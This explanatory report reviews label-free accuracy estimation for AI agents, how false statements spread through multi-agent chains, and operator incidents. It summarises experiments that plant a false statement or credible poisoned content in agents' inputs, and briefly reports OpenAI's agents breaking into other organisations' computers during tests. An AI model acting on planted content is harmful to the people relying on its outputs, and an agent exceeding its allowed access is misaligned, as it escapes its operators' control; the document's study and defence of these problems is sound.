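Garg and colleagues compared these methods on classifiers of photographs, satellite images, microscope images, handwritten digits, product reviews and online comments. They trained each classifier on one dataset, then estimated its accuracy on datasets that differed from the original, for example because the pictures were blurred. They used the correct labels of the new data only to check the estimates. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after calibration on the original data.

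| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Reweighting | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), artificially degraded | 11.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
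| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 14.5 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, although its lead on Amazon reviews was under a point. The large errors of reweighting suggest that the relationship between confidence and accuracy changed on the new data. ATC's estimates were less affected by this, but the theory explains why only for the simplified classifier.

All the methods did badly on animal subtypes that the classifier had not seen in training. The insurer would face the same problem if customers began to claim for electric bicycles. An estimate that is typically off by 14.5 points cannot show whether the agents get 4% or 11% of such claims wrong.

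ATC did well on text when the new data resembled the old. In *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to sort tweets by emotion or emoji and banking questions by topic, then tested them on ordinary test data with no deliberate shift. On the emotion task with all six emotions, ATC's accuracy estimate was off by about 1.3 points, while the estimate from difference of confidences was off by 3.0.

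Maaz and colleagues also proved that ATC's estimate depends only on the order of the scores. If the insurer recalibrates its confidence scores with a curve that always rises, the threshold moves but the estimate stays the same. An agent's overconfidence therefore doesn't affect the estimate unless it changes that order. They found it unclear why the method works as well as it does.

### A changed rule that leaves confidence unchanged

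Next month the insurer changes its terms to stop covering slow leaks, but nobody updates the assessment agent. Suppose 150 of the week's 400 water-damage claims are for slow leaks, all payable under the old terms. The agent pays 135 of them and refuses 15 by mistake. It also gets 25 of the other 250 claims wrong. Under the old terms, it would have made 40 errors, an error rate of 10%.

Under the new terms, the 135 payments for slow leaks are wrong and the 15 refusals are right. With the 25 errors on other claims, the agent now makes 160 errors, an error rate of 40%. But the claims look the same as before, so the agent makes the same decisions with the same confidence. Since 40 claims still score below 0.62, ATC still estimates 10%. The other methods' estimates don't change either, because their inputs are the same.

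The faulty import of last year's policies can mislead ATC in the same way. A confidence-based estimate can change only if the fault also produces a sign the agent can see, such as a missing field or an unusual date.

### Why no method works for every kind of shift

Garg and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, accuracy on new data cannot be determined from checked old data and unchecked new data, even with unlimited amounts of both. The proof compares two situations that produce the same data but differ in accuracy, so no formula can tell them apart using that data alone.

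In one situation, the insurer still covers slow leaks, and in the other it has excluded them. Customers submit the same claims in both, so the agent makes the same decisions and reports the same confidence. The checked sample from last month is also the same. Yet the error rate is 10% in the first situation and 40% in the second. Any method that uses only these data must give the same estimate in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. An estimate of 25%, for example, would be 15 points off in each. Collecting more claims wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both situations.

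The general proof extends this to any problem in which two sets of right answers fit the available data. Garg and colleagues take the inputs on which the two sets differ and construct a classifier that always picks the answer more likely under the second set. This classifier makes more errors under the first set than under the second, although the available data are the same in both cases. A method can therefore work for every classifier only if the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible relation between inputs and right answers.

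For one agent, the changes might happen to cancel out. If a new rule made 20 of its right decisions wrong and 20 of its wrong decisions right, its error rate would stay the same. The insurer could not tell from the confidence scores that this had happened.

Accuracy can be estimated without checking new outputs if a suitable assumption holds. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided that the old data included every kind of input found in the new data. After the hailstorm, for example, the insurer could calculate the new overall error rate before anyone checked a new claim, using the new mix of claims and the old error rates for roof claims and other claims, as long as those rates had not changed.

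A different assumption can give a different accuracy estimate from the same data. Suppose an agent flags a claim as fraudulent whenever it includes an invoice from an unfamiliar repairer. In last month's checked sample of 1,000 claims, 160 of the 200 fraudulent claims and 160 of the 800 honest ones named an unfamiliar repairer. The agent therefore missed 40 fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 160 honest ones, an error rate of 20%. This month, 440 of 1,000 claims name an unfamiliar repairer, up from 320.

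| Assumption | What happened | Wrongly flagged | Missed fraud | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | New repairers opened, and half the claims that name an unfamiliar one are still fraudulent | 220 | 33 | 25% |
| Label shift | Fraud doubled to 400 claims, while fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before | 120 | 80 | 20% |

Label shift means the mix of right answers changes while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Garg and colleagues use a similar mathematical example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions. The insurer needs outside knowledge to choose between the assumptions, such as news of a fraud ring or a list of newly opened repair shops.

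### Inputs far from the reference data

Even under covariate shift, confidence can be unreliable if an input is unlike anything in the training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) therefore added a distance check to ATC in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*. The check uses the classifier's embedding of each input, a list of numbers computed inside the network that tends to be similar for similar inputs.

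For each new input, the check finds the 25 closest training examples and averages their distances from the input. It then compares this average with a limit set so that 99% of the original validation inputs fall below it. The method counts an output as correct only if its input is within this limit and its confidence is above the ATC threshold. A refined version sets a separate limit for each label.

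The researchers tested this on 13 image tasks, with 18 to 259 models per task. The refined check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30%. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Original data and new data | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, then sketches | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Tissue samples, then samples with different staining | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Animals, then new subtypes | 18.0 | 14.5 |
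| Handwritten digits, then house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| Photographs, then paintings, sketches and cartoons | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| Wildlife cameras, then cameras elsewhere | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The check made the estimate worse for the wildlife cameras. Roschewitz and Glocker attribute this to poorly set limits, because the validation data lacked some of the species. They also warn that the check can underestimate accuracy when new inputs look very different, because it counts every distant input as an error. They prefer this to an overestimate, since a low estimate at least prompts somebody to investigate.

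A distance check could flag the insurer's first electric-bicycle claims even if the agent were 95% confident about them. By design, it would also flag about 1% of ordinary claims, which could add up to one percentage point to the estimated error rate. That is large relative to a normal error rate of 4%, so the insurer should measure this offset and subtract it. The check would not detect the new exclusion for slow leaks, because slow-leak claims are no further from the reference data than before.

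### Estimators from 2026

Newer methods try to use more information than a single confidence score. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds predictions from a general image model trained on a much wider range of pictures. Its method, FRAP, first adjusts the general model's probabilities to the same scale as the classifier's. It then combines the two, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination. It applies a threshold to this agreement in the same way as ATC.

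Across 18 test settings, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 12.3 for average confidence. Replacing the general model with random probabilities raised FRAP's error to 8.1, so much of the gain seems to come from the general model's predictions. Those predictions would help the insurer only if the general model had better information. If both models used last year's policy, they could produce the same wrong payment.

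ATC's error also varied widely between tests. For classifiers of handwritten digits, its estimates were off by 2.4 points in Garg and colleagues' tests, 10.3 in the FRAP tests and 49.5 in Roschewitz and Glocker's tests, which used only house numbers as new data. Average confidence was much worse than ATC in Garg and colleagues' tests (14.8 points) but much better in the FRAP tests (2.0). The classifiers and new data differed between tests, and the FRAP tests included classifiers at several stages of training. An operator therefore cannot rely on a published figure for an estimator's error. The insurer could instead take past months for which it later learned the outcomes, run the estimator on the scores alone and compare its estimates with the real error rates.

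Another approach is to set a separate threshold for each label. Classifiers tend to be overconfident about common labels and underconfident about rare ones, so a single threshold can give wrong accuracy estimates for both. The insurer, for example, could use one threshold for payments and another for refusals. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, combine such thresholds with several confidence scores in a tool called MOVAL. They report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification. Their tests covered six image tasks and 6,572 settings. In Roschewitz and Glocker's earlier comparison, separate thresholds improved ATC on most tasks but made it worse on some, including one with 1,139 labels, many of which had few checked examples.

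The mix of labels can also provide evidence of errors. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy after a shift because it ignores changes in which labels the detector picks. Their method compares the detector's current output probabilities with the mix of correct labels in its training data. If the insurer's agent used to refuse 12% of claims and now refuses 20%, a method like this would treat the increase as a sign of errors. That would be right if the agent had started misreading policies, but wrong if more customers were claiming for things their policies exclude.

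### Language models and agents

These tests used classifiers, mostly on images. A search of recent preprints found no direct test of ATC or a similar accuracy estimate on agents or on large language models that write their own answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues leave extending FRAP to language for future work. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 address related questions.

Changes in what users ask affect language models' performance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared 192 real shifts between time periods, user groups and regions, using 81 trained models. Performance fell especially when users came from groups or regions different from those in the training data. The study measured how far prompts shifted and how performance changed, but did not estimate accuracy from confidence.

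Other researchers calibrate a language model's confidence without knowing which answers are correct. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the version of the model from before its final training as the reference. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) learns from whether repeated answers to the same question agree. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, both this agreement and the resulting confidence tracked correctness. But the method relies on calibration questions that resemble the later ones, so the results do not show that the scores would stay reliable if the questions changed.

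Agreement between repeated answers also misses errors that a model makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three additional answers agreed with the wrong one in four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second model's eight. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 on these questions, far above the values that Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents.

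But any method based on a threshold can be sensitive to the wording of the confidence prompt. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and kept the answers the same, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If all of these crossed in the same direction, ATC's estimate would change by 4 to 9 percentage points. An insurer that uses ATC must therefore keep the confidence prompt fixed or choose a new threshold after every edit.

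The threshold is also hard to set when an agent states confidence in round numbers, because many claims can share the same score. Suppose the assessment agent gives 20% of claims a confidence of exactly 85 and 4% a lower one. If the checked error rate is 10%, no threshold has 10% of claims below it. A threshold just below 85 has 4% of claims below it, and one just above has 24%. Token probabilities or a trained predictor would avoid most of these ties.

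These methods also assume that the model stays the same. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's mean confidence was 4 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex's. An operator who switched from GPT-5.2-Codex to Gemini 3 Pro and used difference of confidences would have predicted a success rate of 39%, but the actual rate was 22%. After a switch, the operator needs a new checked sample before using any of these estimates. Even without a switch, a few regular human checks can correct the estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to a model that answers questions.

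## What downstream agents show when an upstream agent is wrong

Estimating accuracy from confidence scores treats each agent as if it worked alone. In a chain, an agent can also be wrong because of the input it received, and its confidence score signals this only if something in the handoff lowers the score. Several papers from 2026 tested what information is passed on in a handoff, how far false statements spread, and how often later agents correct them.

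### How a handoff hides doubt

An agent usually assigns probabilities to several options before it acts, but it hands off only the option it picked. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent can pass on a shaky decision in a form that looks finished, such as a complete database query or a fluent answer, leading the next agent to rely on it more than it should. They call this confidence laundering.

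In their example, an agent has to choose between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. The search tool receives the same query both times. The agent's uncertainty before the choice, measured by entropy (−Σ *p* ln *p*), is 0.23 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, close to the maximum for three options. After the handoff, entropy is zero in both cases because only one query is left.

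No score computed from the handoff alone can distinguish a near tie from a firm decision, because the handoff is the same in both cases and any difference between the scores is random. This holds for any downstream model, however capable. The receiving agent can tell them apart only if it gets more information, such as a note of the doubt or the original evidence. For example, if the assessment agent also sees the claim form, it can notice that the form has "Martyn" and the policy has "Martin".

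For the insurer, this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the lookup agent normally finds two equally plausible customers for 2% of claims, or 40 a day, and a careless merger of customer databases raises this to 10%, or 200 a day. If the agent picks wrongly in half of the 160 additional cases, 80 more claims a day go forward with somebody else's policy, equal to the chain's usual daily number of wrong decisions. The assessment agent still receives complete, ordinary-looking records, so nothing in them would lower its confidence. But ordinary software can count the searches that return two customers, and this requires no confidence score.

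### Sending the doubt along with the answer

The experiments in Shi and colleagues' position paper are small. One tested several language models as downstream agents, with and without a signal about the upstream agent's uncertainty. Every model was less overconfident with the signal.

A second experiment tested which kind of signal works best. Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, answered questions from HotpotQA using web search. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and labelled the model uncertain if the answers differed widely in meaning. A separate predictor then received one final answer, with or without further information, and predicted whether the model had been uncertain.

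| What the handoff contained | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures overstate how well the predictor did. Under the strict definition, the model was highly uncertain on 79% of 600 questions. If the test had the same mix, always guessing "uncertain" would have been right 79% of the time, more often than the predictor was when it saw only the answer or the answer with a score. The AUROCs are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that a sentence describing the doubt is more useful than a score. That suits the insurer, because a lookup agent on any commercial model can write "two customers matched, chosen by postcode". The predictor did best with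 internal states, but the receiving agent has to be able to access and read them, which is difficult when the agents run on different companies' models.

The experiment measured uncertainty, not correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain, so even a perfect uncertainty signal would indicate certainty to downstream agents. After the faulty import, the lookup agent finds exactly one policy for each customer, last year's, so it has no uncertainty to pass downstream.

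### How one false statement spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions in each of six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted another agent as having adopted the statement if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the statement only to reject it. This measures a kind of correctness, but not confidence.

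In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the statement by the end, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. The layout affected how fast the statement spread. In chains, such as those built with LangChain and MetaGPT, it spread one agent at a time. In star layouts, such as LangGraph's, it spread to all the agents once the central agent had adopted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where agents broadcast to each other, it spread in three message steps or fewer.

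Xie and colleagues call this outcome false consensus. It occurs when the share of agents that have adopted the false statement stays above a set threshold for a set number of rounds, so a brief confusion that the agents sort out does not count. The AI Village agents that spent four days looking for an invented contact list probably came close to it.

The researchers also fitted a model of the spread, borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the statement, β the chance that it picks the statement up from one sender in one round, and δ the chance that it drops the statement again. The next round's probability is

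*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads.

| Layout | β | δ | Share of agents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The recovery rates are worrying because agents almost never dropped the statement once they had adopted it. Repetition also makes adoption much more likely. With β at 0.37, an agent adopts the statement 37% of the time when it hears it from one sender, and 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³) when it hears it from three. The model treats the three senders as independent even though they all got the statement from the same place. If the chain's β of 0.92 applied to the insurer, a falsehood from the intake agent would reach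 the letter agent through all three handoffs 78% of the time.

Xie and colleagues use this model to derive a warning sign for operators: a falsehood grows if βρ(A) is greater than δ. A is the table of which agent reads which, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue. For a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the rule would predict no growth. But a single falsehood can still reach the last agent in such a chain, so the insurer should not take a low value as reassurance.

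How far a falsehood spreads also depends on where it enters. In the two star layouts, a falsehood planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in an outer agent reached 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The insurer's equivalent of the central agent is probably the policy database, which every assessment depends on. The data imported into it therefore deserves more checks than any single agent's output.

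The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct with time, but its evidence is weak. Agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated material when the researchers intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6. That total is bound to grow until someone intervenes, so it shows how much there is to clean up but not whether the agents resist correction.

If a falsehood crosses the whole system within a few messages, the upstream and downstream charts change within minutes of each other, or not at all. A chart of daily averages would show no gap between the lookup agent's problems and the assessment agent's. An early alert can still protect tomorrow's claims, but comes too late for those already in the chain when the fault began.

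### When later agents correct the error

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers and wrote an improved version. The errors in the main results were the models' own. The researchers split each answer into individual claims and scored them from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (unsupported), using a check against reference facts and an LLM judge. They measured answer quality but not the agents' confidence.

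In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, so later agents seemed to remove unsupported claims. Factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

Part of this fall reflects which model came last. The averages for each model exactly match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third in these runs. Llama 3 may write more cautiously. The paper also tested the models in different orders, which helps to separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it wrote first and 0.326 to 0.338 when it wrote last, so reading earlier answers accounts for a little more than half of the apparent improvement. Its factual accuracy was about 79% in either position, so the drop in accuracy may have more to do with Llama 3 than with the length of the chain.

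Following individual claims from one agent to the next gives a better idea of what happened to the errors.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed as it was | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It had been right, and the next agent spoiled or removed it | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed | 1.6% |

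More than a quarter of these claims passed through unchanged or got worse. Some of the improvement also came from deleting text, which lowers the score but can remove something useful. If the insurer's letter agent dropped a sentence about the customer's right to appeal, a score for unsupported claims might even improve.

The errors here were of a different kind from those in Xie and colleagues' study, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A language model trained on a great deal of text about DNA can recognise a wrong statement about it, but its training data won't show whether a company moved a data source last week or which policy a particular customer holds. The insurer's agents would presumably correct "hail damages only cars" and accept a wrong policy number. Scores in Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment also varied by subject, from an average of 0.265 for photosynthesis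 to 0.487 for black holes, a wider gap than the one between the first and last agents. If an operator charts such a score for a whole chain, a change in what customers ask about can easily affect it more than a change in the agents.

### Adding upstream risk to an agent's own

If the doubt does reach the next agent, the operator still needs a rule for combining it with that agent's own. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, use a formula known as a noisy-OR. An output is wrong if the agent makes a mistake of its own or if it accepts a mistake from at least one agent upstream. With *u* for the agent's own risk of error, *r*ₚ for the risk of upstream agent *p*, and αₚ for the chance that a mistake by *p* gets through, the combined risk is

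*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) × ∏ₚ(1 − αₚ*r*ₚ).

Suppose the assessment agent estimates its own risk of error at 0.05, the lookup agent's risk is 0.30, and 80% of the lookup agent's mistakes get through to the assessment agent. The chance that a mistake arrives from upstream is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. The chance of no mistake from either source is 0.95 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.722, so the combined risk is 0.278, or about 28%, while the assessment agent alone would report 5%.

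The same rule can be applied to each agent in the chain in turn. If each of the insurer's four agents has a 5% risk of its own and 80% of mistakes get through each handoff, the combined risk rises from 5% at intake to 8.8%, 11.7% and finally 13.9%. If every mistake gets through, the final risk is 18.5%, which corresponds to the 81% success rate for four independent agents.

α is hard to estimate because nobody knows in advance which upstream outputs are wrong. Liu and colleagues asked the receiving agent to state how far it adopted each message, then checked its answers against cases where the upstream answer was known to be wrong. The receiver repeated the error 5% of the time when it reported the lowest adoption and 97% of the time when it reported the highest. So agents described fairly well how much they had relied on a message, even though they often failed to notice that it was wrong.

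One of their examples shows why this is useful. Four painters each work 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one works. The answer is 189. Two of three expert agents divided this by four and got 47.25, while the third got 189. A summarising agent sided with the two and put its own risk of error at only 0.10. It had adopted the wrong answers at 0.9 each and the right one at 0.3. With the experts' own risks of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, the formula gives

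1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.469.

Liu and colleagues measured both confidence and correctness in four-agent systems on school mathematics, medical exam questions and Python tasks, using several small and medium-sized open models. For Qwen3-8B, the table lists the final answer's AUROC based on the last agent's stated confidence, then on the combined score.

| Layout and task | Last agent alone | With upstream risk |
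|---|---|---|
| Chain, mathematics | 0.505 | 0.680 |
| Chain, medicine | 0.600 | 0.791 |
| Chain, Python | 0.562 | 0.577 |
| Experts and a summariser, mathematics | 0.516 | 0.577 |
| Experts and a summariser, medicine | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Experts and a summariser, Python | 0.580 | 0.630 |
| Agents that each give a full answer, mathematics | 0.486 | 0.563 |
| Agents that each give a full answer, medicine | 0.718 | 0.854 |
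| Agents that each give a full answer, Python | 0.511 | 0.583 |

This is the closest any of these papers comes to answering the operator's question. The last agent's own confidence was often no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding information from upstream usually improved it, by a lot for some models and less for others. Across all the models and both kinds of local score in the main comparison, the median gain was about 7%, and in a few cases the combined score was worse. For Gemma 3 on mathematics with a summariser, adding upstream information lowered the AUROC of token probabilities from 0.535 to 0.498. The figures cover all wrong answers, including those that the last agent got wrong by itself.

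The combined score improves alerts less than the table suggests. If the lookup agent's stated risk rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the combined risk at the assessment agent rises by 0.19, from 0.088 to 0.278, while the lookup agent's own chart rises by 0.25 on the same day. An operator who already charts every agent therefore sees the problem first, and more clearly, on the lookup agent's chart. The combined score is more useful for choosing which individual claims a person should review, because it picks out confident assessments that depend on doubtful lookups.

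The formula also works only if the upstream agent reports a higher risk when it is more likely to be wrong. After the faulty import, half the policies for one region are wrong, but the lookup agent might still report a risk of 0.05. The formula then gives 8.8%, the same as on an ordinary day. With the true upstream risk of 0.5, it would give 43%.

### A receiver that corrects its sender

In Liu and colleagues' formula, higher upstream risk never lowers downstream risk if the receiver's own risk and its acceptance of the message stay the same. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that this leaves out part of what happens between agents. A receiver that rejects a message may be correcting a mistake or replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and which is more likely depends on whether the sender was right.

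The formula does allow for rejection through a low α, which brings the upstream contribution close to zero. But it has no way to count a rejection as good news when the sender was probably wrong, or as bad news when the sender was probably right. Ganguly and colleagues train a model that estimates two effects for every exchange: δ⁰ if the sender was right and δ¹ if it was wrong. It weights them by the sender's estimated risk and adds the result to the receiver's own score on a log-odds scale, where log-odds are ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)):

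log-odds of *r* = *b* + Σₚ[(1 − *r*ₚ)δₚ⁰ + *r*ₚδₚ¹].

Suppose the assessment agent sets aside the policy it received from the lookup agent and searches for another. Its own risk is 0.05, which gives *b* = −2.94. The model has learned that such a move raises the log-odds of an error by 0.5 when the lookup agent was right and lowers them by 1 when it was wrong. If the lookup agent's risk was 0.30, the assessment agent's risk is now 5.2%. If the lookup agent's risk was 0.90, the assessment agent's risk is 2.2%, because it was almost certainly right to look again.

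They tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using three layouts and three sets of questions. Like Liu and colleagues, they measured both estimated risk and correctness. The new model raised the last agent's AUROC by about 0.05 on average over the baseline, but it did not beat the simpler formula in every setting. In chains working on mathematics, it scored 0.711 against the formula's 0.620 with the smallest Qwen3 model and stated uncertainty, but 0.723 against 0.783 with the largest Qwen3 model and a token-entropy score.

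The objection is sound, but the better model needs past runs with known right and wrong outputs for each agent, and it can score an exchange only after the receiving agent has answered. An insurer with enough checked claims to train it on could still use it to hold back a payment. The noisy-OR needs no training, so an operator could start with that.

### Handing over the alternatives

A combined score can mark a claim as risky, but it doesn't help the next agent find the right policy. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the confidence laundering group, proposes doing this by keeping several possible answers at the handoff, each with a weight and some data from the model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, a trained update changes the weights. In a simplified form, the update multiplies each weight by a factor for how well the evidence fits that answer, then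 rescales the weights to add to 1.

With the insurer's two customers, the lookup agent might pass on Martin at 52% and Martyn at 48%. If the spelling on the claim form favors Martyn four to one, the weights become 0.52 and 1.92, or 21% and 79%, and the assessment agent would use the right policy. If the lookup agent had passed on only Martin, the assessment agent would have had no alternative to switch to.

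In the experiments, one agent received private evidence and listed possible answers. A second agent received this list, the question and further evidence, but not the first agent's evidence. The researchers measured confidence and correctness with two open models and four sets of questions. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set. On yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, it reached 0.796 with Qwen3-8B (compared with 0.704 for the best of four earlier methods) and 0.766 with Mistral 7B (compared with 0.579). LProp's answers were also correct more often.

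These results support the claim that losing the alternatives, as well as the scores, makes upstream errors hard to repair. The full method needs access to the models' internal states and training on questions with known answers, so most operators who rent their models cannot use it. But they can add a field to the claim record for the second-best customer match. This can't fix every error, because the upstream agent supplies the list of candidates. If an import has replaced this year's policy with last year's, the right policy isn't on the list.

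### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

When four agents accept the same policy, they usually haven't checked it independently. In a chain, three of the four may only have read what the first one wrote. Even agents that work separately can make the same mistake, especially if they use the same underlying model. The 60% rate of identical wrong answers, from the evaluation of more than 350 models that Reid and colleagues cite, comes from comparing different models. The rate for two agents on one model is presumably higher.

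This limits what the insurer gains from a second assessment agent. The first agent is wrong on 80 claims a day. If the second were wrong independently on 4% of claims, it would also get about three of those 80 wrong, and comparing the two would expose nearly all the errors. But if the second is wrong on half of the 80, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the two agents agree on 24 wrong decisions a day. Comparing them would still expose the other 56, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence that a decision is right than if their errors were independent. When both agents read the same outdated policy, the comparison exposes almost none of the errors it causes.

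Shared errors also make the noisy-OR inaccurate, because it assumes that mistakes are independent. If three upstream agents each have a risk of 0.10 and every mistake gets through, the formula gives a combined upstream risk of 27%. If the three always fail on the same claims, the true figure is 10%. But shared mistakes are probably more likely to get through, because a receiver has more trouble rejecting three matching wrong answers than one, as with the painters, where a majority of the experts was wrong. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the operator can't tell from the scores which is larger.

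A second check is more useful if it uses a different source of information. The insurer could compare the policy record with the premium the customer paid, instead of asking another agent to read the same record. An ordinary program can do this, and it would find a mismatch with last year's policy whenever the price had changed.

### Broken records, plausible errors and planted content

The same upstream agent can send a damaged record, a believable mistake or something an attacker wrote, and different signals respond to each.

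| What arrives from upstream | Technical errors | Receiver's confidence | A better signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record in a broken format | Rise at once if software checks the fields | Not tested in these papers | Failed checks for each pair of agents |
| A plausible mistake | Usually unchanged | Often little better than chance at marking wrong answers | The sender's own doubt, or a conflict with other evidence |
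| Content planted to be believed | Usually unchanged | Not tested in these papers | Comparison with a record the attacker could not alter |

A broken format is the easiest fault to detect, because failed checks on the record's fields raise the recorded error rate for that handoff within minutes. Without those checks, the assessment agent may guess the missing values, and a fault that software could have caught becomes a plausible mistake.

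Liu and colleagues' AUROCs are the best available evidence on plausible mistakes. With Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of the last agent's stated confidence ranged from 0.486 to 0.718 across the nine tests. A large fault could eventually move a daily average of that confidence at the upper end of this range, but not at the lower end, whatever the alarm rule. The uncertainty of the agent that made the mistake is a more promising signal, if the handoff or the log preserves it.

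Planted content is harder to detect because its author wants the agents to accept it. It can enter through a document that an agent retrieves, a shared memory or a message from another agent. When Xie and colleagues sent a false claim without supporting context, it seldom reached the final output, but when they made the same kind of claim look credible, it did so in more than three-quarters of runs in five of the six frameworks. They did not record how confident the agents were, so the experiment cannot show whether a confidence alert would have fired.

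Liu and colleagues warn that their formula may fail when someone manipulates an agent's input, because misleading text can make the agent both more likely to err and more willing to accept what it reads. The formula treats the two as independent. An attacker who targets a few claims also changes the daily average confidence very little. Ten poisoned invoices among 2,000 claims would lower it by only 0.0015, even if the agent's confidence fell by 0.30 on each of them.

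Security guidance increasingly treats the spread of a fault as a separate problem. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives cascading failures their own category in its top ten for agentic applications. This division is sensible because one team can try to keep false content out while another assumes that some will get in and limits how far it spreads.

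Xie and colleagues' defence takes the second approach. A program between the agents splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them and, depending on the settings, checks uncertain claims against outside evidence. This prevented the falsehood from reaching the final output in at least 89% of runs. The insurer could also chart how many claims the program rejects each day, which would give it a signal that doesn't depend on any agent's confidence. But like AWS's grounding check, the program needs a correct reference. If somebody has altered the policy database, the program will send true statements back as errors.

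## Incidents that operators noticed late: degraded Claude answers and unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents

Unlike the researchers who planted falsehoods in experiments, operators of real systems have to find out for themselves what is wrong and where it entered. In 2025 and again in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers for weeks before the company found the causes. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and OpenAI learned of it days or weeks later. Both companies have published accounts of what their engineers noticed and when, but readers mostly have to infer what a chart of confidence or technical errors would have shown.

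### Three overlapping faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the first period to three faults in the software that runs Claude.

| Fault | Began | Models | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | 4 September |
| Corrupted token choice | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code | 2 September |
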